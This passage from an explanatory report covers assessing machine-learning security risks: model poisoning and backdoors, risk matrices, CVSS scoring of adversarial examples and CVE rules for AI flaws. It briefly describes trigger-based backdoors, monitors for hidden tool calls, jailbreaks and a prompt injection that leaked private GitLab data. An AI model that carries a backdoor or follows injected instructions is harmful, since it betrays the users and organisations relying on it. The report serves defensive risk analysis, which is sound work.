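The insurer can also test the finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to detect poisoning, suggests what to look for, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests or turns hostile toward a named person. But if the behavior needs a trigger, the tester has to guess it. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, direct questioning raised suspicion about every model with an unconditional preference (and about 30% of clean ones), but did much worse when the preference needed a trigger.

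Monitoring the model's behavior is more promising, because a backdoor must eventually change that behavior to do harm. The monitoring system in *SilentCall* caught every hidden tool call in its test, with a false alarm rate of 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 legitimate calls a day would produce about 173 false alarms, which somebody has to review. Restricting the model's permissions would be less work for the insurer, since a model that drafts letters doesn't need to run commands. Together with a short list of approved publishers, this restriction would justify a low likelihood rating for serious harm, though not for poisoning itself.

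### Buying a model as a service

A law firm that rents a chatbot can't check the model file, the parameters or the training data, which the supplier may have collected from the whole web. The firm has mostly indirect evidence, such as the supplier's description of its data sources and backdoor tests. The firm can also keep a set of legal questions with known answers and rerun it whenever the supplier changes the model. This would catch a general decline in quality but would miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

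The firm's main control over the supplier is the contract. It can ask for notice before the model changes, the option to stay on a fixed version for a while, prompt warning if the supplier discovers poisoning, and a promise not to train on customers' conversations without permission. A small customer may get nothing beyond the standard contract, but it can still report suspected poisoning, since most AI vendors with disclosure policies accept such reports. It can also decide what the chatbot is allowed to do. This matters more than the contract, because someone who has to read a draft before it goes to court will catch some errors, whatever caused them.

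The firm has no sound basis for a number in the likelihood column. It can write "unknown, outside our control" and focus on limiting the harm.

### Can an ordinary supplier-risk process carry this?

Many companies already review suppliers before signing a contract, using questionnaires, certificates and incident clauses. There is a good case for adding poisoning to this review instead of creating a new process. The review already has an owner, and it exists for cases where a company depends on something it can't inspect, such as how a software vendor builds its updates. Companies could add a few questions about data provenance and notice of model changes to the existing questionnaire.

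The objection to the form is that it covers the wrong things. A supplier can encrypt everything, restrict access and pass every audit while training on web pages that an attacker wrote. It may answer every question honestly but incorrectly because it doesn't know its data is poisoned. A review at purchase is also of little use if the supplier replaces the model six months later. Free downloads often bypass purchasing, so a data scientist can bring in a model or dataset without the procurement department knowing.

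On balance, the supplier process can cover the risk for the law firm, which has few other options, as long as the firm repeats the review when the model changes. It can cover part of the risk for the insurer if the insurer treats every downloaded model, adapter and dataset as a supplied product, with a named publisher and a stored hash, and if its machine-learning team does the testing that procurement staff can't. It doesn't work for the shop, because although the dishonest seller may well be a trading partner, no supplier questionnaire covers the seller's clicks. The shop has to track that risk in its own register.

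## Scoring a payment model on a risk matrix

A company that knows who can corrupt a model's data still has to score the risk for its risk register. Many companies do this with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood band with an impact band. This section uses a fictional payments company to show how model-level attacks score on such a grid.

The company processes card payments for online merchants, and its model blocks payments that look fraudulent. Every month the company retrains the model on recent payments. Any payment that a cardholder has disputed as fraud goes into the training data with the label "fraud".

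The company's first concern is evasion. Fraudsters with stolen card numbers make small purchases to learn which amounts, times and merchants the model accepts, then spend heavily in that pattern until staff notice. Individual fraudulent payments get through every day, and the company already counts them as ordinary fraud losses, so this row of its risk register covers only whole campaigns. Staff estimate an 11% chance of a campaign in a given year, and a cost of €110,000 if one happens.

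The other worry is poisoning, in which a dishonest merchant recruits people to buy from its competitors and then dispute the genuine purchases as fraud. After the next retraining, the model blocks honest customers whose payments resemble the disputed ones. The company loses fees, and some merchants leave before anyone finds the cause. Staff put the likelihood at 9% a year and the cost at €900,000.

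### Two scores in the wrong order

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* describes matrices with three to eight bands on each side. The payments company uses five.

| Band | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below €10,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 10% | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 3 | 10 to 30% | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 4 | 30 to 70% | €1 million to €10 million |
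| 5 | Above 70% | Above €10 million |

Staff find the band for each estimate and multiply the two band numbers. They can also multiply the estimates themselves to get the expected loss, which is the average cost per year over a long period.

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11%, band 3 | 9%, band 2 |
| Impact | €110,000, band 3 | €900,000, band 3 |
| Matrix score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
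| Expected loss per year | €12,100 | €81,000 |

Poisoning costs nearly seven times as much on average but gets the lower score. The five-by-five matrix from BSO (2026), which provides support services to Northern Ireland's health system, grades scores of 4 to 6 as "moderate" and scores of 8 to 12 as "high". A manager who used this matrix and dealt with high risks first would start with evasion, because poisoning is graded only moderate.

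Both calculations use the same estimates, so the error comes from the bands. Losses of €110,000 and €900,000 fall in the same band and get the same loss score, while going from 9% to 11% crosses into a higher band and raises the score by half.

Renumbering the bands wouldn't help, because any method that uses only these bands and gives more points for a higher likelihood must rank evasion first. Finer bands may not be enough either. If the company split impact band 3 at €300,000, poisoning would move up to band 4 and score 8, still below evasion's 9.

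The multiplication is also doubtful in itself. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that band numbers only put things in order. Band 3 is above band 2, but it isn't one and a half times as much of anything. Multiplying band numbers is therefore no more meaningful than multiplying "unlikely" by "moderate".

### What Cox showed in 2008

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox, is the best-known criticism of risk matrices. Cox studied their mathematical properties and found four limitations, all of which affect the payments company.

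Poor resolution means that very different risks get the same rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. On the company's matrix, a score of 9 from two band 3s covers expected losses from €10,000 (10% of €100,000) to €300,000 (30% of €1 million). The cell for poisoning covers €1,000 to €100,000. The two ranges overlap between €10,000 and €100,000, so the company can't tell from the scores alone which risk is larger.

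That overlap causes ranking errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that goes through Cox's proofs, explains why no grid can avoid them. On a graph of likelihood against impact, all risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve. An expected loss of €30,000 could be a 30% chance of losing €100,000, a 10% chance of losing €300,000 or a 3% chance of losing €1 million. The borders between a matrix's cells are straight horizontal and vertical lines, so the curve must cut through cells with different scores.

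Official matrices also produce errors of this kind. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks graded under a US military standard. One releases an ounce five times an hour, and the other releases ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but the standard grades the first medium and the second high, even though the first releases 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

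Cox proposed three modest requirements for a risk matrix. Every risk in the top grade should be larger than every risk in the bottom grade. A small increase in likelihood and impact shouldn't move a risk straight from the bottom grade to the top. Risks of equal size should get the same grade, at least at the two extremes. A matrix that meets all three must give the bottom grade to every cell in its lowest likelihood band or its lowest impact band. If the matrix is three-by-three or four-by-four and has three grades, only one pattern is possible.

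BSO's matrix doesn't fit this pattern because it grades a rare catastrophe as moderate, which a health service may have good reasons to want. But even a matrix that meets Cox's requirements separates only the top grade from the bottom one. The payments company's risks fall between those grades, where the requirements allow a smaller risk to outrank a larger one.

Cox's third limitation is that a company can't allocate its security budget well from matrix categories. Suppose a spending cap on each card would cut the cost of an evasion campaign from €110,000 to €95,000. That would lower the impact from band 3 to band 2 and the score from 9 to 6, but save only €1,650 a year on average. Checking disputes before they enter the training data might cut the cost of poisoning from €900,000 to €150,000. This would save an average of €67,500 a year, but the score would stay at 6. A manager whose target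 is to reduce the number of high scores would choose the spending cap.

The last limitation is ambiguous inputs. Cox argues that nobody can objectively assign a severity category to an uncertain consequence, so two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways. A poisoning attack might usually cost €50,000, because staff notice the blocked customers within days, but occasionally cost €5 million. An assessor who thinks of the usual case would choose impact band 2, and one who thinks of a bad case would choose band 4. With likelihood band 2, the first would score the risk 4 (moderate) and the second would score it 8 (high).

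### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. This can happen when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events tend to be less likely.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out Cox's construction. It uses a two-by-two matrix in which a risk is low if both likelihood and severity are low, medium if one of them is high, and high if both are. Every risk lies on a line where likelihood falls as severity rises. Let both run from 0 to 1, with the border at 0.5, and let likelihood be 0.75 minus the severity $s$. The size of the risk is then

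$$R = s\,(0.75 - s)$$

Severity and likelihood are both below 0.5 only when $s$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and there $R$ is between 0.125 and about 0.14. Everywhere else on the line, one of them is high, so the matrix grade is medium, but $R$ is below 0.125. For example, a risk with severity 0.1 and likelihood 0.65 has size 0.065 and is graded medium, while one with severity 0.35 and likelihood 0.4 has size 0.14 and is graded low. Every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one, so using the grades to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk is worse than picking at random.

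Real risks rarely lie on such a neat line. Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much damage a looser negative correlation does, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still separated medium-risk infections from low-risk ones without an error, although the low grade covered a thousandfold range of risk. A medium risk came out smaller than a low one only after the researchers added four made-up infections, fitted to the trend in the data. They concluded that the problem was real but that its practical scope was limited in this case.

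The payments company's matrix is also less bad than its two risks suggest. If risks were spread evenly over the two cells on a logarithmic scale, with frequency and cost uncorrelated, a risk from poisoning's cell would be larger than one from evasion's cell only about 8% of the time. But in security, frequency and cost may well be negatively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this wherever people have already worked to make the worst events rare, and a company that fights fraud every day will have many small losses and few large ones. Evasion and poisoning fit this pattern, since the cheaper attack is the likelier one. The company can check by plotting the frequency and cost of every risk in its register. If most of them run from frequent and cheap to rare and expensive, it shouldn't use the scores to rank them.

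### Likelihood has two halves

So far, the company's likelihood estimates have had no stated basis. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) explains how to estimate likelihood when the threat is a person. Assessors first rate how likely someone is to start the attack, based on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. They then rate how likely the attack, once started, is to cause harm, based on the organization's weaknesses and safeguards. They combine the two ratings into an overall likelihood.

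*Fixing NIST 800-30*, an article from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a competing method, illustrates this with attacks that flood a website with traffic. The assessor estimates how likely such an attack is and how likely it is to cause downtime. A busy website may have enough past attacks in its logs to estimate both.

The company can directly study the chance that poisoning the payment model would cause harm. Its staff can copy the model, add a few thousand false disputes to last month's data, retrain the copy and count how many honest payments it blocks. They can also check whether anyone would notice in time. But no test on the company's own systems can show how often someone will try, which is the attempt frequency in the chain of probabilities for poisoning. Dispute records help only a little, because people also dispute genuine purchases to get their money back, and the records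 don't show whether anyone meant to influence the model.

Evasion is easier for the company to score. Fraudsters are certain to keep trying it, and the company can tell how often they change their methods if its fraud records note how each fraudulent payment got past the model.

NIST's rating scales reflect the same difficulty. The scale for accidents includes frequencies, with "moderate" meaning one to ten times a year. The scale for attacks has no frequencies, and "moderate" means that the adversary is "somewhat likely" to start an attack, which scores 5 out of 10. NIST notes that the result is a score based on evidence, experience and judgment, not a likelihood in the strict sense.

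Suppose tests show that a poisoning attempt would be highly likely to cause harm. In NIST's example table, the overall likelihood is then low if the chance of an attempt is very low, moderate if that chance is low or moderate, high if it is high, and very high if it is very high. The company can't measure the chance of an attempt, so the overall likelihood could be any of the four grades from low to very high.

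Organizations don't have to use that table. NIST lists several other rules and leaves the choice to them, as long as they state which one they used. For an attack with a low chance of an attempt (2 out of 10) and a high chance of harm (8 out of 10), the rules give these results:

| Rule | Overall likelihood of poisoning |
|---|---|
| Take the higher rating | High |
| Take the lower rating | Low |
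| Use only the chance of an attempt | Low |
| Use only the chance of harm | High |
| Average the two equally | Moderate |

The two ratings can also affect each other. NIST expects attackers to avoid attacks they think will fail, and to shift toward easier targets and methods when defenses improve. If somebody published a working method for poisoning payment models, as Skylight Cyber did for getting past Cylance, the chance of an attempt could rise within days, even if nothing at the company had changed.

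Assessors may also discard poisoning before they score it. NIST's list of hostile events includes injecting "false but believable data" into an organization's systems, which describes the false disputes well. But assessors first judge whether each event is relevant, on a scale from "confirmed" (the organization has seen it) and "expected" (its peers have) down to "possible" (a somewhat credible source has described it). An organization with a high tolerance for risk is likely to want stronger evidence. If the payments company considered only events that it or its peers had seen, it would probably discard poisoning, because a successful attack is hard to recognize.

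### How people score without a history

A risk register usually needs a likelihood rating even when nobody has any figures. A common answer is some version of "unlikely", as it was among Grosse and colleagues' respondents. At the payments company, that answer puts poisoning in likelihood band 2, with a score of 6.

Krisper notes that people avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of such methods, in which 75% of all answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. These findings concern scoring in general, not threats without a history, but an assessor who picks the middle band when in doubt would give poisoning a 3 and a score of 9. That would raise the risk from moderate to high without any new information about the attack.

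*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reports that people tend to treat probabilities up to about 5% as zero and to overweight those between about 5% and 40%. A rare attack may therefore get no attention at a probability of 4% and too much at 9%. People also judge an event as more likely if they can easily recall examples, so remembering Microsoft's Tay chatbot may make poisoning seem more likely.

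People can agree on words and still mean different things by them. David Budescu and colleagues studied how readers understood the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which "very likely" means a probability of more than 90%. Readers took it to mean anything from 43% to 99%, according to an article on matrices from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Large differences remained even when people had specific guidelines, according to Eight to Late. The payments company has percentages on its bands, which should help, but two analysts can still read only the word "unlikely" and ignore the percentage. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, also lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of matrices.

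Some assessors avoid the problem by ignoring the chance of an attempt. NIST permits this, on the assumption that someone will carry out any attack that could cause harm. This cautious approach would keep poisoning on the list. But most models are easy to fool, so nearly every model-level attack would get a high likelihood, and only impact would distinguish them. Evasion and poisoning at the payments company are both in impact band 3, so they would tie.

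A single band also hides how uncertain the assessor is. Staff might believe that the chance of poisoning is between 0.1% and 20% a year, which covers bands 1 to 3. Krisper points out that a matrix cannot record this range. Once someone writes "2" in the register, the guess looks the same as a rating based on years of fraud data.

### How far the defense of matrices holds

Matrices remain popular despite these criticisms. Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that they keep a workshop on track, produce quick results and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot acknowledges that users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings.

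Discussing a risk matrix is especially useful for model-level attacks, because the people who understand them are often in different departments. At the payments company, the fraud team knows how criminals behave, the data scientists know that disputes are used in retraining, and customer service would be the first to hear from blocked customers. A risk matrix workshop may be the only occasion when all of them discuss the same attack. The company loses most of the benefit of that conversation if it records only a score of 6 in the register.

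There is less evidence that the grid itself improves decisions. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, summarized a review that found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk management. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices weren't always better than a short text at conveying the same information. People understood a matrix better when its labels showed how fast the bands grew, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The payments company could label its impact bands this way to remind readers that band 4 is ten times band 3, but the labels still wouldn't separate two losses in the same band.

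The strongest argument for risk matrices is that quantitative methods need the same guesses. Defenders of matrices often say that numerical data are "scarce or nonexistent", in Wall's words, and Talbot (2023), in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, warns against trusting quantitative analysis without looking at its inputs. Wall replies that experts should help build a numerical model instead of choosing bands, and demonstrates this with earthquake damage. But nobody can supply the average number of attempts to poison payment models each year, the way geologists can for earthquakes, so the defenders are right that a calculation in money also starts from a guess about how often attempts occur.

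But the payments company used the same four estimates for both methods, and its matrix went wrong because sorting them into bands discarded the fact that one loss was eight times the other. Keeping the estimates also lets the company see how much a bad guess matters. Evasion has an expected loss of €12,100 a year, so poisoning, at €900,000 an attack, is the larger risk if its likelihood is above about 1.3% a year. Staff who can't say whether the true figure is 3% or 20% may still be able to agree that it is more than one attack in 75 years. If they can't, they at least know that the ranking depends on that question.

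Wall argues that risk depends on how the decision maker feels about each outcome as well as on expected loss. A company with €500,000 in reserve should give a single loss of €900,000 more weight than it has in the average, which would move poisoning further ahead of evasion.

Vatanpour and colleagues recommend using matrices to inform decisions, not to drive them. The payments company could use the grid in the workshop, then record the estimated ranges of likelihood and loss, and separate entries for the chance of an attempt and the chance of harm, with a reason for each. When two risks are close on the grid, whoever sets the budget can compare their expected losses. The separate entries also make the register easier to update, because a new test of the model changes only the chance of harm, while news of a real attack on another payments company mainly changes the chance of an attempt.

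## The 2020 vulnerability notice for adversarial examples

The payments company had to produce every score itself. With an ordinary software flaw, others have usually assigned it an identifier, listed the affected products and rated its severity before a company looks at it. On March 19, 2020, CERT/CC, the coordination center that had also handled the Cylance bypass, applied this process to adversarial examples by publishing vulnerability notice VU#425163.

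The 2020 notice concerned gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, whereas most vulnerability notices concern a particular product. Gradient descent measures how wrong the network's answers are on some examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The notice's four authors warned that an attacker who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained this way can force it to make arbitrary errors.

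### The claim and the advice

The authors defined the flaw formally, starting from the goal of training:

$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(f(\theta,x),\,y\big)$$

Here $f(\theta,x)$ is the network's answer to an input $x$, $y$ is the correct answer, and the loss $L$ grows as the answer gets worse. The ideal parameters $\theta_\star$ give the lowest average loss. Finding them usually takes too much computation, so developers use gradient descent to find a good enough set, $\hat\theta$. The authors claimed that for any network fitted this way, an attacker can start from an input $x$ and find another input $x'$ that differs from $x$ by less than an arbitrary amount $\epsilon$ but gets a completely different label.

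Taken literally, this claim is too strong. A typical network's output changes smoothly with its input, so if it clearly recognizes an employee in a photograph, a small enough change to the photograph won't alter the answer. But experiments suggest that the change needed is often too small for a person to notice, which is still a security risk where face recognition controls a door. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

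CERT/CC gave examples to show how much the consequences vary. An attacker who supplies an audio clip can choose the words that a speech recognition system transcribes from it. In March 2019, researchers made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on the road of a closed course. In January 2020, others demonstrated similar attacks with projected images.

The notice recommended, first, training models on adversarial examples and testing them against known attacks, for which free software libraries exist. Second, it recommended defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection around the model. Its authors knew of no specific practical solution, and warned that cleaning up inputs beforehand or hiding the model's gradient doesn't work against an attacker who knows about the defense. Only whoever trains a model can follow the first recommendation, so a company that bought its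 face reader can do little more than ask the supplier for test results. It can follow the second by also requiring a badge.

CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the notice didn't concern any specific product. It also left every field of the CVSS severity rating blank, and the page shows a base score of 0, as the Cylance page does. A CVSS score of 0 calculated from completed fields means that a flaw does no harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. CERT/CC had not reached that conclusion about adversarial examples, but software that imported the score without checking for blank fields would rank the flaw as least severe.

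### How the same flaw scores 10.0

Three of the notice's authors and a colleague, April Galyardt, later filled in the blanks as a thought experiment in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. They used CVSS version 3.1, in which an analyst answers eight questions, called base metrics, for the "reasonable worst case".

| Metric | Question | Options | Choice and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Physical, local, adjacent, network | Network: some attacks plausibly work remotely |
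| Attack complexity | How hard is the attack to carry out reliably? | Low, high | Low: attackers can automate it |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None, low, high | None: attackers may be able to submit inputs without logging in |
| User interaction | Must another person do something? | None, required | None |
| Scope | Can the attack affect more than the flawed component? | Unchanged, changed | Changed: fooling a model can change what a car or robot does |
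| Confidentiality | How much secret information leaks? | None, low, high | None: set aside for the exercise |
| Integrity | How badly can the attacker corrupt data or results? | None, low, high | High: the attacker decides the answer |
| Availability | How badly can the attacker disrupt the system? | None, low, high | High: a car forced out of its lane could crash |

CVSS gives each answer a weight. Multiplying the weights for the first four answers gives the exploitability score:

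$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$$

A high loss of integrity or availability has a weight of 0.56, and no loss has a weight of 0. The three impact answers combine to $1-(1-0)(1-0.56)(1-0.56)$, or about 0.806. When the scope is changed, the impact score and the final score are:

$$\text{Impact} = 7.52\,(0.806-0.029) - 3.25\,(0.806-0.02)^{15} \approx 5.76$$

$$\text{Score} = 1.08 \times (5.76 + 3.89) \approx 10.4$$

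The scale stops at 10, so the flaw scores 10.0, the highest possible severity.

The score of 10.0 combines two different attacks. The remote attacker comes from a case like the speech recognition service, and the crash comes from the stickers on the road. A remote attack without a crash would score 8.6 if the other answers stayed the same. The stickers require somebody to visit the road. The physical option in CVSS is meant for attackers who touch the vulnerable device, so it doesn't quite fit the stickers, but choosing it would give a score of 7.3. A score of 10.0 would require an attacker who could crash cars remotely, and neither example involved one.

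For most software, an analyst can work out a reasonable worst case because the program has a known job. Gradient descent trains models for photo albums, spam filters and driving systems, and an analyst can't tell from the algorithm which of these uses to consider. A wrong name in an online photo album would score 5.3 if the analyst counted it as a small loss of integrity without wider effects, and 0 if they saw no security harm in it. If analysts always have to assume the most dangerous use, the photo album gets the same 10.0 as the driving system.

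Spring and colleagues thought a score of 10.0 was out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They suspected that the problem was CVSS itself, which had drawn similar complaints from people who work with medical devices, industrial control systems and robots.

A defender of CVSS could reply that companies aren't supposed to rank flaws by the base score alone, and can use the environmental metrics to adjust it to their own situation. This would correct the photo album's score, but the company would first have to work out who can reach the model and what its answers are used to decide, so the published score would save it very little work.

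### What would happen if the flaw had a CVE identifier

CERT/CC didn't give the notice a CVE identifier, so it was left out of processes that rely on one. The National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have an identifier, and US federal agencies told to patch all "known" vulnerabilities usually take this to mean the ones in the database. Commercial scanners also depend on identifiers. Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if gradient descent went through this identifier-based process.

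The first difficulty is that no vendor is responsible for gradient descent, which has many variants and which researchers were already using on neural networks in the 1980s. Methods have received vulnerability identifiers before, including MD5, an old way of computing file fingerprints that researchers learned to defeat. But a standards body had published MD5's specification and could stand in for the vendor. There was also no list of the products that use gradient descent, so CERT/CC wouldn't have known whom to warn.

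A scanner probably couldn't find the flaw. Vendors of proprietary products rarely reveal which algorithm they used, so a company's staff would have to go through its inventory and mark the affected systems by hand. If they didn't, the identifier would never be linked to a system in use.

Even a company that found all its affected systems would have no patch to install, so the identifier would stay open indefinitely. Many organizations have policies that require a prompt fix for anything with a CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues thought the best available outcome might be that owners realized they had more vulnerable systems than they thought, and reconsidered whether they needed those systems or how well they had protected them. That would be useful, but a company could get the same benefit without an identifier by listing its models and recording who can submit inputs to each one.

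Spring and colleagues also tried giving identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from two publicly available models that detect people in images. Advice on a specific attack can be more practical, such as making staff wear uniforms or switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern. But all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defenses, so every released model would have an open identifier, usually with a critical score. They expected at most several hundred identifiers a year for models, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019.

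### Why the rules would have allowed one

Despite these problems, Spring and colleagues concluded that the assignment rules of the time favored giving the notice an identifier. Under those rules, an issue should count as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy. They argued that a classifier's policy could be an acceptable error rate, and that an attacker violates that policy by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare.

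The number of identifiers to assign depended on whether the method could be used securely. If a method can be, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. This applies to computer arithmetic with decimal fractions, which produces known errors that careful programmers can avoid. If there is no secure way to use the method, a single identifier covers it everywhere. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the notice would get one identifier. The flaw also met the remaining conditions, such as being public.

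Several analysts at CERT/CC still thought an identifier was the wrong label. They pointed out that nobody owns the algorithm, that attackers have more access to some models than to others, and that policies requiring quick fixes would be impossible to follow. They preferred to list the problem as a type of weakness. The paper makes no final recommendation and leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

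### Listing it as a weakness type

A separate catalog, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. Buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the available space can hold, is a weakness type, while a buffer overflow in one version of one browser is a vulnerability and can get a CVE identifier.

MITRE's *CWE-1039* has covered adversarial examples since March 2018, two years before CERT/CC's notice. It applies to products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognize complex inputs but don't properly detect or handle inputs altered to cause a wrong answer.

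A security team can write "CWE-1039" in its risk register, test reports and incident records so it can later find every entry about the same problem. It can also use the catalog's suggested measures as a checklist when it reviews a new system. The most useful measure for the face check at the office door is to call a guard when the model's confidence is unusually high or low. Another suggested measure is to give outsiders less detailed output, which would have stopped Proofpoint's filter from leaking its scores.

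MITRE also suggests cleaning or transforming inputs before they reach the model, but CERT/CC had warned that this fails against an attacker who knows about it. It may still stop careless attackers, for example by removing invisible characters from email, but a team shouldn't record it as a strong control against determined ones.

CWE-1039 is a weakness type with no severity score or list of affected products, so it can't help a company rank its risks. It concerns altered inputs, so it doesn't describe poisoning, which corrupts training data.

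Few vulnerability records use the label. cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, a page in an online index of CVE records, lists only three, one of which describes a flaw that let a user of a product called Aidex list other users' credentials. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, from another vulnerability database, includes a flaw that let attackers bypass Snort, Cisco's mainly rule-based engine for inspecting network traffic. The Proofpoint identifier arguably belongs there too, but it is filed under "Incorrect Comparison", one of two broader categories that contain CWE-1039. A count of evasion flaws based on the label would therefore include unrelated flaws and miss some evasion flaws.

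### Which AI flaws get an identifier in 2026

The CVE Program, which runs the identifier system, has since taken a position on AI, but mostly on AI applications. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2024), its governing board and other participants worked through examples of AI flaws at a workshop in March 2024 and decided that nothing prevented them from assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models. Under the program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, the organizations that assign identifiers may not base their decision solely on a product's use of AI. They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and lean toward assigning one when the decision is unclear.

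These rules address only some of the objections from 2020. A record must still list at least one affected product, which is difficult for an algorithm that thousands of products use. Products that were never publicly available should not get identifiers, which excludes the online shop's review classifier and the payments company's fraud model even if an attacker poisons them.

The 2026 edition of the CVE Program's rules also changed how they treat evasion. Under the 2024 wording, getting past a detection product wasn't normally a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The new wording excludes "inherently imperfect detection" in general, except where the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the product's implementation has a specific flaw. Spam that slips past a filter therefore normally gets no CVE identifier. The Cylance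 bypass might still qualify, because the researchers traced it to a specific weakness in how the product scored files.

According to the CVE Board (2025), a working group on AI had drafted a playbook by October 2025 with more detailed guidance, covering prompt injection and model files that run malicious code when loaded. Its members stressed that most problems arise in the applications built around models. *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran, describes the group's early conclusion that a prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally wouldn't qualify for a CVE, while one that exposes personal data could.

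NVIDIA's security staff make the fullest case for this approach in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. They argue that a model fooled by an adversarial example is working as designed, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to control access or detect the malicious input. They compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The database works correctly, but the application should have cleaned the input. They also argue that an identifier that only repeats that models can be fooled gives nobody anything to act on.

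The second argument is convincing for gradient descent as a whole. The comparison with SQL injection is weaker, because programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, but nobody knows how to clean an image so that it can't fool a classifier. The comparison also works poorly for products whose security depends on recognition. A customer who buys a face login system expects it to keep strangers out, and the supplier can improve the model and ship a new version.

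Flaws in such products do get CVE identifiers. One in Apple's Face ID received CVE-2019-8760, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644*, an entry in a threat-tracking service, describes a medium-severity flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, that let an attacker at the device impersonate someone else. The flaw is filed under CWE-1039, which fits in this case.

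NVIDIA accepts one possible exception for models, a backdoor that an attacker plants through poisoned training data, because the result is a specific file that people can identify and avoid. The CVE rules also allow, but don't require, an identifier for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. The board's October 2025 minutes don't mention poisoning, so a company can't count on its scanner to flag a backdoored model.

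| Attack | Identifier under the 2026 rules? |
|---|---|
| Evasion of gradient-trained classifiers in general | Arguable, but the record must name a product |
| Altered face fools a commercial login product | Yes, there are precedents |
| Altered email gets past a spam filter | Normally no |
| Attacker plants a backdoor in a publicly released model | Possible, at the assigner's discretion |
| Fake clicks poison the shop's own classifier | No, the model was never publicly available |
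| Prompt injection exposes private data in a commercial product | Yes, there are precedents |

One precedent in the last row is CVE-2024-3303, described in GCVE's *CWE-1427*. Prompt injection let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software developers. The record lists the product and the affected versions, so a scanner can find them and an administrator can install a newer version.

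CERT/CC has meanwhile worked on identifying whom to warn. Its parent institute helped develop FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report an AI flaw in a standard format and send the report to developers, government agencies or CERT/CC. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the institute's Lauren McIlvenny explains that people who find a flaw often tell only one vendor, although it may affect many products built on the same technology. CERT/CC can now review a report, look for other affected vendors, and issue an identifier or a notice.

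This would have been useful for the two T-shirt models, whose copies and descendants are spread across many projects. But vendors who learn that their classifiers can be fooled still need a remedy, and CERT/CC's advice from 2020 remains adversarial training and defense in depth. More critical scores for flaws without patches would also add work for people who are already busy. Participants in the vulnerability system reported sharply increased workloads at a July 2026 meeting, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

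## Four severity scales applied to 56 attacks on language models

In the CERT/CC analysts' thought experiment, a score of 10.0 covered every model that learns by gradient descent. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, instead scored 56 individual attacks on language models. They wanted to know whether a security team could use existing scales to decide which attacks to deal with first.

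The 56 attacks come from research papers, eight for each of seven types. Two of the types are jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules. In one, the attacker has a copy of the model, and in the other, the attacker can only send it prompts. The other five types are prompt injection, evasion, poisoning (including backdoors), extraction of private data from a model, and inference attacks, which reveal whether a particular text was in the training data.

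| Scale | What the assessor rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | Eight multiple-choice questions about access and technical harm | A formula gives 0 to 10 |
| DREAD | Damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, each out of 10 | The average of the five |
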